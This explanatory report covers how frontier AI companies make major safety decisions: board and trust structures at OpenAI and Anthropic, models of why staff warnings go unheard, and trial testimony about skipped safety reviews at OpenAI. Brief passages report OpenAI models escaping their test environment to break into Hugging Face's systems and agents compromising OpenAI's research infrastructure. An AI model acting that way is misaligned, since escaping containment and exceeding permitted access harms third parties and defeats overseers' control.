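# How AI Companies Exclude Staff from Major Decisions, and the Limits of Internal Safety Governance

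## Who makes the major decisions at an AI company

A frontier AI company, also called an AI lab, develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the best known. Their researchers and engineers build the models, test them for dangerous abilities and watch how they behave in use, so they are often the first to learn of a problem. But authority over what happens next lies mostly with a chief executive, a board of directors, and whoever has the power to choose that board.

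People disagree about whether staff at AI companies have enough say in major decisions. Current and former employees have complained, in court and in public letters, that executives made decisions without telling them or bypassed a safety review. Companies need to act quickly, keep some things confidential and know who is responsible for what, which would be impossible if everyone had to agree to everything. Judging the complaints requires knowing who has the formal right to decide and distinguishing between degrees of participation.

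### Five kinds of major decision

A major decision is a choice with large safety consequences. Five kinds come up again and again.

- **Releases.** A release puts a model in the hands of customers or the public. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall it afterwards.
- **Pauses.** A company can stop training or testing a model, and must later decide when to resume. OpenAI paused some work in 2026 when its model Astra approached the company's own danger threshold for cyberattacks, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring.
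- **Restructurings.** These change who controls the company, and so who will take all the other decisions.
- **Military contracts.** These can put a model to uses that its builders never had in mind. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to reveal whether its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board that oversees safety, reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.
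- **Disclosure of incidents.** On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

Testers usually have evidence relevant to a release or a pause, but seldom to a restructuring, which executives, investors and lawyers tend to negotiate in private. An employee can therefore have a strong claim to be heard on one kind of decision and a weak claim on another.

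### The chain of authority

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors. The directors appoint the chief executive, whom they can dismiss, and approve the largest transactions. The chief executive runs the business and delegates most decisions to managers and staff. AI companies have added internal safety bodies at two levels of this chain. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group works within the company. It judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, under OpenAI's published rules for testing dangerous capabilities and responding to them (its safety framework). OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is made up of directors and can delay or stop a release.

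OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how PBCs differ from ordinary companies. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, his offer was so far above the company's estimated worth that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a PBC could have considered the public's interest as well.

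The form widens what directors may consider and leaves them much discretion. Experts interviewed for the same article thought Anthropic had wide leeway in deciding how to measure its own benefit to society, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expected the real test to come when that benefit starts to cost money. OpenAI's directors have less discretion over safety and security decisions, because a condition of the company's 2025 restructuring allows them to consider only its mission. Neither arrangement gives employees, as employees, a vote or a right to information.

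### OpenAI and Anthropic

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, a public benefit corporation named OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. *Not For Private Gain* adds that only the Foundation can appoint directors, but others can also dismiss them. The Foundation does not need a majority of the shares to exercise these powers. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, it held 26 percent, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest.

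The OpenAI Foundation's board formally supervises the PBC's board, but the two have largely the same members. At first, Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, was the only director on the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the PBC's. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed a second such director, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and now also sits on the SSC. Both may observe the PBC's board but not vote there. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, two business leaders whom the Foundation recruited the same year, joined both boards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, also sits on both, so he belongs to the body that can replace the directors who supervise him.

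Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. They choose their own successors, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The trust elects four of the company's seven directors, according to the prospectus for its November 2026 stock-market listing (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Shareholders elect the other three, but the seven co-founders jointly own a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of that vote, so they can fill those seats whatever the public shareholders want.

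Choosing directors is most of what the Trust can do. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy; executives and staff decide how to build, train and deploy the company's models, and the board oversees them. The trustees do advise Anthropic's board and leadership. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the charter in force shortly before the listing also required Anthropic to notify the trustees before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

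Directors chosen by the Trust took years to become a majority of Anthropic's board, and they soon lost that majority. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that they outnumbered the other directors, but one of them resigned in May and the seat was still empty in early October. Although the Trust had the right to elect a majority, the vacancy left three Trust directors and three others, and loops notes that the chief executive had the right to break a tie.

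It is also unclear who can override the trustees. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. After the company filed to go public in October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Mowshowitz also thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Its membership partly supports this view. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists a health-charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may be excellent judges of a director, but it is less clear that they would spot a flaw in a model's safety tests without help from the staff.

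Employees can take part in overruling the Trust through an unusual class of stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes shares for employees other than the co-founders, which have no economic value but carry votes on "certain limited matters". A month earlier, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a press report that such shares would break ties on some corporate issues. Popular AI describes the votes as covering specified protections, which suggests that employees would vote on questions about the company's constitution and not on whether to release a model. Staff still have a formal vote, and OpenAI mentions nothing similar in its own account of its structure.

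### The other three companies

At Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, no body like the Foundation or the Trust has a role in electing directors. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so its leaders answer to Alphabet's management and board. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds about 60 percent of the company's votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX has since listed on Nasdaq, according to the brokerage Webull.

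| Company | Form in late 2026 | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit foundation | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Listed PBC | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (four seats); shareholders, with a founder majority (three seats) |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet's shareholders, for the whole group |
| Meta | Listed company | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most votes |
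| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed company | SpaceX's shareholders, with Musk holding significant voting power |

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, can outvote all other shareholders combined in electing the board that is supposed to supervise him. An employee who fails to persuade him cannot appeal to anyone else in the company with enough votes to overrule him.

Investors' influence is harder to judge, because the size of their stake often doesn't match their voting power. Zinner reports that after the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4 percent, in shares with no vote on general matters. Contracts can give an investor leverage that its shares do not. The chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached set milestones. Other suppliers have rights over when Anthropic can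 draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner adds that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

### Degrees of participation

Between complete ignorance of a decision and the power to block it lie several intermediate positions. For any one decision, an employee or a safety body occupies one of six:

1. *Not told.* They never learn of the decision from the company, or learn of it by accident.
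2. *Told afterwards.* The company informs them once the matter is settled.
3. *Told before.* They have notice, and can object if they choose, but nobody has asked for their opinion.
4. *Consulted.* Someone with authority asks for their view while the outcome is still open.
5. *Able to delay.* They can hold the decision up, for instance until a test is complete.
6. *Able to vote or veto.* The decision cannot go ahead against them, or they have a counted share in making it.

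SpaceX's acquisition of xAI is an ordinary example of a major decision that a typical engineer learns about only after it is made. Musk announced the deal in a signed public statement on a Monday, and a memo gave employees the combined company's valuation the same day, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. A few senior people must have known earlier, since somebody had to prepare the deal. This is normal, because companies usually keep mergers secret until they announce them, and most engineers have no role in one.

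The same body can have more power over some decisions than others. Anthropic's trustees vote on directors and advise on the company's direction, but the charter in force before the listing entitled them only to advance notice of the transfer of a powerful model. Describing a company's safety body as "powerful" or "weak" is therefore of little use without specifying the decision.

People are excluded from a decision when they do not learn of it in time, when nobody consults them, or when decision-makers bypass a review that the rules require. Nearly every employee goes unconsulted on nearly every decision, but lack of consultation becomes a serious complaint when someone's job or a written rule gives that person a part in the matter. An xAI engineer who read about the merger in a memo has little reason to complain of not being consulted. A safety lead would have strong reason to complain if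 the rules required their approval before the merged company put a model to a new use, and they heard of that use from a customer.

Ordinary delegation, by contrast, often lets staff make the decisions. Not For Private Gain recounts that in the weeks around the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's employees decided how to test a model of unknown ability, whether and how to supervise it, and how soon to resume after a partial repair. No board could make all those choices itself. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier failures of containment. If nobody did, directors lacked information that employees had.

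Being heard and overruled is different from being left uninformed. Suppose a tester recommends a month's delay, and the chief executive reads the report, discusses it with the tester and releases the model on schedule, perhaps rightly. Only a power to delay or veto the release could have changed that result. Earlier notice or better access to documents would not have helped this tester, though they might be enough for someone whom executives had not informed. The two cases are harder to tell apart when executives make up their minds before consulting staff, because a consultation held for show looks much like a real one from outside.

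### How far to trust the evidence

Charters and share filings are the best evidence of who has the authority to make decisions, but they are poor evidence of who actually made them. Anthropic's filing shows that the Trust can elect four directors, but no filing could show what those directors would do if the staff and the chief executive disagreed about a release. Some of the relevant documents are also unavailable. In October 2026, loops complained that Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the Trust.

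Company statements come from people with an interest in looking responsible. Critics and former employees also have interests, whether in a cause, a lawsuit or their own reputation, and each saw only part of what happened. Witnesses in court can be punished for lying, but lawyers choose the witnesses and questions to win a case. A trial can therefore establish that a particular review did not take place without covering twenty others that did.

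The known cases do not show how common exclusion is, because they became public through someone resigning, suing, leaking a document or speaking to a reporter. A safety team that received timely notice and got the delay it asked for has no reason to call a journalist, so the public record tends to overstate the problem. But employees who fear for their jobs or shares also keep quiet, which hides some cases of exclusion. Nobody outside the companies knows which effect is larger.

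## Theory: why warnings may not reach decision-makers, and whether staff should have a say

Staff may keep quiet because they are content, because they are afraid, or because they don't expect anyone to act on what they say. Telling these reasons apart requires understanding when people speak up and what happens to their warnings.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual starting point is *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman. Someone who thinks an organization is getting worse can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organization, makes people less likely to leave and so gives them more reason to complain.

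The threat of exit can strengthen voice, because a company that wants to keep an employee has a reason to listen to them. The 2023 staff letter at OpenAI was powerful because nearly everyone threatened to leave. But actual exit often weakens voice, because the people who care most about a problem tend to leave first. A safety team that loses its most worried members may raise fewer concerns even though nothing has improved.

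A resignation also gives a board little information, because a researcher who leaves in protest looks much like one who is tired or has a better offer. The researcher could explain why they left, but their contract may forbid it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist, and several other prominent researchers were leaving. Google DeepMind had also delayed models that year.

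Hirschman also saw that leaving doesn't always get a person away from the harm. A researcher who quits over a dangerous model could still be harmed if the company releases it. Such a person has a reason to stay and argue, and may stay too long. Hirschman's example was George Ball, a senior State Department official in the Johnson administration who argued for years against escalating the Vietnam War. His colleagues came to treat him as the in-house dissenter, and listening to him let them feel they had heard the other side while they continued to expand the war.

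### Boards that learn from managers

Directors work part-time and depend on managers to write their board papers, set much of their agenda and choose who presents to them. They therefore judge a chief executive largely on information the chief executive supplies.

A warning can lose its substance on the way to decision-makers even if nobody lies. Suppose a tester writes two worried pages about a model, a team leader shortens them to a paragraph, and a vice president reduces the paragraph to an amber box on a slide. If a warning passes through four people, and each preserves its substance 80 percent of the time, it arrives intact only about 41 percent of the time (0.8^4).

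Managers may also withhold information on purpose. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, models this choice. A chief executive who tells directors more gets better advice from them, but also makes it easier for them to interfere. A stricter board may therefore be told less. Appointing tougher directors would not be enough to fix safety oversight, because they would also need information that doesn't come through management, such as from their own staff or private meetings with testers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, but to use that power well, its members need to know when there is a reason to.

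### When an employee reports

A simple model helps to separate the reasons for keeping quiet. An employee reports a hazard when

p × B > q × L

Here p is the chance that the report changes the decision, B is the value the employee puts on that change, q is the chance of retaliation, and L is what the employee would lose from retaliation. That loss could include a job, a reputation, and perhaps vested equity (shares they have already earned). All four are the employee's own estimates and may be wrong.

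Suppose, hypothetically, that p is 10 percent, B is 100, q is 30 percent and L is 50. The expected gain from reporting is 10 and the expected loss is 15, so the employee says nothing. Halving q cuts the expected loss to 7.5, and the employee reports. Doubling p instead raises the expected gain to 20, and the employee also reports. But if p is zero, no amount of protection will lead the employee to report, because the employee expects to gain nothing from it.

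Several things can make p low. Managers may ignore the report, or it may get lost. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to stop its deal with the Pentagon. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner's proposal reached the chief executive, went to policy staff and lapsed. Sometimes the company has given up the power to decide. In May 2026, Fortune quoted a post in which Turner said that Google "affirms it can't veto usage" under the deal. If so, persuading Google's managers that a particular use was wrong would not be enough to stop it.

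The usual remedies work on different terms.

| Remedy | Term it moves | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | Lowers q if it deters retaliation, and L if courts award compensation | Does nothing for someone who expects managers to ignore the report |
| Secure equity and freedom to criticize | Lowers L | Makes unfounded criticism cheaper too |
| Anonymity | Lowers q | May lower p, since nobody can ask the author questions |
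| Rewards | Raises B | May attract weak claims |
| Worker voice (any standing way for employees to influence decisions) | Raises p, and may lower q | May slow decisions |

In a small team, anonymity protects staff less than it appears to. A warning detailed enough to convince a director often contains facts that only a few people know, so managers can guess who wrote it. Worker voice can lower q because a representative can raise a concern without naming the person who had it, and because it is harder for managers to punish fifty people than one.

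The model leaves out conscience. Some people report because they think it is right, whatever the odds, which adds a term on the left for them that no remedy controls. The model also assumes that every report is true. If staff become three times as likely to report everything, the board will also hear more false alarms, and after a dozen of those, directors may take the next warning less seriously, which would lower p for everyone.

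### Ten people who know

Suppose ten employees know of a hazard, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it to the board, independently of the others. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so the board has about a 40 percent chance of finding out. Raising each employee's chance of reporting by 10 percentage points, to 15 percent, doubles the board's chance of finding out to about 80 percent (1 − 0.85^10).

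This depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The ten probably have the same manager and similar contracts, so when one is afraid, the others probably are too. If they hold shares, a coming stock-market listing or tender offer (an arranged sale in which investors buy employees' shares) also gives them all the same reason to wait.

Suppose the mood in the company is fearful nine times in ten, and then nobody reports. The rest of the time it is open, and each of the ten people reports with probability one half. Each person still reports 5 percent of the time on average, but the board now hears a warning only about 10 percent of the time.

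| How the ten decide | Board hears, if each reports 5% of the time | Board hears, if each reports 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 40% | 80% |
| According to a shared mood, as above (open three times in ten for the 15% case) | 10% | 30% |
| All speak or all stay silent | 5% | 15% |

Each of the ten may also assume that somebody else has already spoken. The tenth report of the same hazard is unlikely to change anything, so each person's p falls as the number of witnesses grows.

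If employees stay silent for the same reason, telling more of them about a hazard does little to get word of it to the board. Changing that shared reason, such as a contract term that frightens them all, does far more. Willingness to speak up can also spread among employees. The current and former AI company employees who signed the 2024 Right to Warn letter, which asked for freedom to raise concerns, ran less risk together than each would have run alone.

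### The case for worker voice

Protection makes reporting safer. Worker voice also gives staff influence, which needs a justification of its own.

The most obvious reason to give staff a say is that they know about risks first. *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too* (Andrias, 2026) described the people who write the code, train the models and watch the models' abilities grow as increasingly alarmed about what they are building and for whom. Early knowledge matters most before the company takes a step it cannot undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

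Staff also know how much to trust a test result. A director may read that a model scored below the danger threshold, but the tester knows whether the model had enough time and the right tools, and whether anyone tried hard to make it succeed.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, but AI companies have nothing comparable, so officials usually learn only what a company chooses or is obliged to disclose. Sofia Liguori, a physicist who resigned from Google DeepMind over its military contracts, says no AI regulation can succeed unless workers have the power to speak (Steinhorn, 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*). That may be too strong, since a regulator could demand documents or send inspectors, but a regulator that relies on the company's own reports has the same problem as a board that relies on its managers.

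These are good arguments for informing and consulting staff, and perhaps for letting testers delay a release, but weaker arguments for giving staff a vote. Andrias, who directs the Columbia Labor Lab, wants workers to help decide what their companies build, for whom, and for what uses. But whom a model should serve is a political question, and knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an authority on it.

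### The case against, and some replies

One objection to giving staff a say is that nobody elected them. A few thousand well-paid specialists are not a cross-section of the public, and if they could veto a military contract, they might obstruct the defense policy of an elected government. Supporters of worker voice can point out that executives and investors are also unelected, but that doesn't give staff a mandate. A better answer is that the objection applies mainly to a veto. Testers don't need the public's authority to ask for another week to finish an evaluation.

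Many employees also own shares. Those whose savings depend on the company's value gain from a fast, successful release much as investors do, so giving them a vote may just add votes for speed. Companies could reduce the problem by choosing representatives who hold no equity. Anthropic's special employee shares, which carry limited votes but no economic value, don't solve it by themselves, because an employee who also owns ordinary stock still gains when the price rises.

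Staff also don't all want the same thing. In November 2026 two unions asked a British government body, the Central Arbitration Committee, to clear the way for a union ballot at Google DeepMind. The company replied that it had listened both to employees who wanted a union and to those who opposed one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes a report in WIRED. Even supporters have different reasons for wanting a union. Steinhorn found that much of the union drive came from anger over the Israeli military's use of the company's technology in Gaza, while one member had joined out of a wider concern about authoritarian governments. One DeepMind employee thought that Americans in the field worried more about AI's threat to human survival than about military contracts.

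Staff who vote to form a union may still disagree about a particular release, but that is a poor reason not to ask them. If a third of the testers thought a model was unsafe, a sensible director would want to know, even if the other two thirds were satisfied.

According to Steinhorn, Google DeepMind's management argues more narrowly that employees may negotiate over hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. This argument concerns what the law obliges the company to discuss, and the company could still agree to discuss more.

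A more serious objection is that giving staff a say could slow urgent decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company shut down a service used for training on July 20, 2026, after discovering that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had compromised its research infrastructure. Nobody would want the company to hold a staff vote before acting in such an emergency, but a power to delay releases wouldn't slow a shutdown. The hard cases are releases that themselves prevent harm, such as a tool for finding security flaws before criminals do, because a week's delay also hurts people.

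Each extra person who knows a secret could leak it. This is a strong objection to telling staff about merger terms or an unpatched security flaw, but a weak one to sharing test results, which the testers already have. A few elected representatives who promise confidentiality would add little risk, and employees who have an effective way to raise concerns inside the company have less reason to call a reporter.

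### Does staff leverage shrink as models improve?

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and sold it to Google, at first sought "trustless" safety guarantees, meaning ones that would hold without relying on anyone's goodwill. He later decided to build "real trust" instead and have a seat at the table when safety issues came up, according to an essay Turner published in the online publication Transformer after quitting. Turner doubts that the seat has achieved much.

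The machine-learning researcher Andreas Kirsch criticized this reliance on trust in *Trust is not Governance* (2026) and argued that staff leverage shrinks as AI models improve. In the reporting model, a company that can't easily replace an employee has more reason to act on their warning (higher p) and less inclination to punish them (lower q). Once an AI model can do the employee's job, p falls and q rises.

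AI does more of the research than it used to. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

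Junior researchers have the most to fear from this. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that GPT-5.6 would be preferable to a human research intern for most tasks. The reporter concluded that the company would probably offer few internships.

This doesn't show that OpenAI could do without its researchers. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before OpenAI's September report needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced, and OpenAI says people still choose the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

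Better agents can make a researcher harder to replace. Some researchers now use up to $23,000 worth of agent work a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). If one of them resigns, the company loses the person who knew what all that work was for. So each researcher who directs agents may have more leverage, though there may be fewer of them.

Organizers at Google DeepMind think they have plenty of leverage for now. They told Steinhorn that the company worries about attrition and has had no layoffs in years, and Liguori argued that AI companies could not withstand a strike because their systems need continuous maintenance. But these people are promoting a union, and strikes by technology workers don't always disrupt the employer much. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) recounts that technology workers at the *New York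 Times* were well organized when they walked out on Election Day, but failed to disrupt operations. In the "research strikes" that Fortune (2026) described in May, DeepMind staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini. This would delay the next model but leave the current one running, and AI agents could do some of the missing work.

Factors other than automation also weaken tech workers. JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, labor organizers interviewed by Jacobin, say the decline began around 2022, when interest rates rose and employers turned against staff activism. They argue that companies deliberately targeted groups such as AI ethics teams for layoffs. No AI agent could do half a day of research in 2022, so Kirsch's argument can't explain that part of the decline. If Google DeepMind really has avoided layoffs, Tan and Redwine's account doesn't fit every employer either.

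Kirsch is probably right about the direction. The effect already seems visible for interns, but it is too early to claim it for senior researchers. That is limited comfort, because senior people tend to be closer to executives and own more equity, so they may be the least inclined to use their leverage.

Automation may also reduce the number of people who notice a problem. According to EconoTimes, agents did best, at 79 percent, on monitoring training runs, work in which a person might notice something strange. OpenAI says that fewer researchers now come to the sessions where colleagues help with failed experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. If the number of employees who know of a hazard fell from ten to four, and each independently had a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that the board would hear of it would drop from 40 to about 19 percent.

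OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anyone who expects employees' leverage to fade has a reason to use it to secure written rights before then, and the DeepMind employees who spoke to Steinhorn gave this as a reason to unionize now. A statute would be harder for a company to escape than a voluntary policy, which it can withdraw once it no longer needs the people who asked for it.

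### Predictions

If these arguments are right, there should be evidence for them in testimony, contracts, cases and campaigns involving AI companies, and in the experience of other industries.

1. **Fear or futility.** If fear of retaliation is the main obstacle, more people should speak once a company removes a threat, for example by releasing former staff from a non-disparagement agreement. If futility is the main obstacle, staff who are perfectly safe will still keep quiet, and those who do speak will mostly complain that nothing happened.
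2. **Boards that hear late.** Directors who depend on managers should often learn of a bypassed review or an incident from someone outside the management chain. Committees with their own staff should learn sooner.
3. **Warnings in clusters.** If employees share the same fears, there should be long silences and then several warnings close together, perhaps after a prominent resignation or a lawsuit. Independent decisions would produce a steadier trickle.
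4. **Money.** Public critics should come disproportionately from people who have left, sold their shares or given them up. When a share sale is near, staff should tend to side with investors.
5. **Leverage.** If Kirsch is right, petitions and strike threats should win less as agents take over more research, and should fail first where junior staff make up most of the signatories. If Tan and Redwine have the better explanation, the decline should begin around 2022 and ease when employers compete for workers again.

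## What sworn testimony shows about bypassed reviews at OpenAI

Much of what outsiders know about skipped safety reviews at OpenAI comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which a federal court in Oakland, California, tried in April and May 2026. The witnesses spoke under oath and opposing lawyers could question them, so their evidence is more reliable than a podcast interview or a resignation post. But the case was about money and a charity's purposes, and safety reviews came up mainly because Elon Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Sam Altman was dishonest and that OpenAI had strayed from its mission.

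### The lawsuit and its outcome

Musk co-founded OpenAI, donated $38 million early on and left its board in 2018, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). In August 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, OpenAI itself and Microsoft. Two claims came to trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*: breach of charitable trust (using a charity's assets for something other than its purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else).

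Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). He also asked the court to undo the 2025 restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports OpenAI's reply that Musk had at times pushed for a for-profit subsidiary and that he sued because he could not get full control of the company. Musk also owned a competitor, xAI.

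Nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its finding, but she adopted it and dismissed the claims on May 18, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

The case was decided on the time limit for filing suit, so the court never ruled on whether Altman had misled anyone about a safety review, and the verdict neither confirms nor refutes what the witnesses said about safety.

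### The model that Mira Murati sent for review

OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was supposed to conduct the disputed reviews, which in 2022 and 2023 were meant to examine the company's models before release. The DSB was an internal company body, not part of the board of directors.

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. On May 6 the jury watched a video of her deposition, in which she described a dispute over whether a new model had to go to the DSB. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, gives the clearest account of it:

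1. Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB.
2. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and is now its chief strategy officer.
3. Kwon's account did not match Altman's. Murati called this a "misalignment" and said she had confirmed that the two men "were not the same thing" in what they were telling her.
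4. To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the DSB.

A lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had told her the truth about the legal department, and she answered "No." She could testify first-hand to what each man told her, and the mismatch between their accounts is good evidence that Altman's statement was wrong. It is weaker evidence that he lied, because he may have misunderstood a lawyer rather than made the clearance up.

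By Murati's account, nobody skipped the review. But Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Murati was probably referring to the same model, and if so, her testimony contradicts Molo's claim that it was released without a review.

Molo made this claim while questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He charged Musk's side $1,500 an hour and estimated that it had paid him $300,000 to $375,000 so far. More important than the payment, Molo had asked him to assume the facts, so his answer is an opinion about how a board should respond to a bypassed review and isn't evidence that one took place.

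Some documents from the time support part of Murati's story. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, wrote a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, it included screenshots, and he sent it only to the independent directors, who were already in discussions with him. *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI deposition* (2025), a blog post about the same testimony, says some screenshots concerned tension between Altman and Kwon over GPT-4 Turbo and the DSB. So Murati's complaint did not originate with Musk's lawsuit.

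However, the memo does not add a second witness, because nearly all of Sutskever's evidence came from Murati and he never verified it with anyone else, according to the blog post. Murati had heard one allegation, about why Altman had left an earlier job, from a colleague whom Sutskever never asked about it. The screenshots are better evidence than such hearsay, but Murati chose which ones to pass on.

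### Altman's answer

Altman testified on May 12, six days after the jury watched Murati's deposition. When Molo asked on cross-examination whether he always told the truth, and brought up Sutskever's and Murati's testimony that he did not, Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge). He disagreed with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. He said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" in his dealings with the board that dismissed him.

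Neither account includes a specific reply about the DSB. Treating that as an admission would be unfair, because the questions they describe were mostly about Altman's character. Molo spent more than ten minutes on people who had called Altman a liar, until the judge wanted him to move on. That morning she had snapped at Musk's lawyers when they asked permission to raise safety concerns about AI. A trial on a different subject might have revealed what Kwon said to Altman, and when.

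### GPT-4 in India

In the separate incident in India, Microsoft did release a version of GPT-4 to the public, through its Bing search engine, before the DSB had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its AGI readiness team, testified about the release the day after the jury saw Murati's deposition. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for the highly capable systems it aims to build.)

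Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk. She objected because she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes that people could rely on. Schizer made a similar point about process. The argument is reasonable because staff who learn that a review is optional for a harmless model have less reason to expect one for a dangerous model, and nobody can be sure whether a model is harmless until the review is over.

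Microsoft deployed the model, not OpenAI. That doesn't excuse OpenAI if it had promised its staff that the DSB would review every model first, but it does change the remedy, because a rule that binds only OpenAI's managers can't stop a partner with a copy of the model from releasing it to customers.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account from outside the trial, adds that Altman did not tell the directors about the India test. According to the same account, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee run jointly by OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

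All three episodes involve a version of GPT-4 and a safety body, which makes them easy to confuse.

| Episode | The complaint | Did the model skip review? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Altman wrongly told Murati that lawyers had exempted the model | No, according to Murati | Murati's sworn deposition; screenshots in Sutskever's memo |
| GPT-4 in India | Microsoft deployed the model before the DSB evaluated it | Yes, at first | Campbell's sworn testimony |
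| Three GPT-4 enhancements | Altman told directors that a committee had approved all three, when it had approved one | Unclear | *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* |

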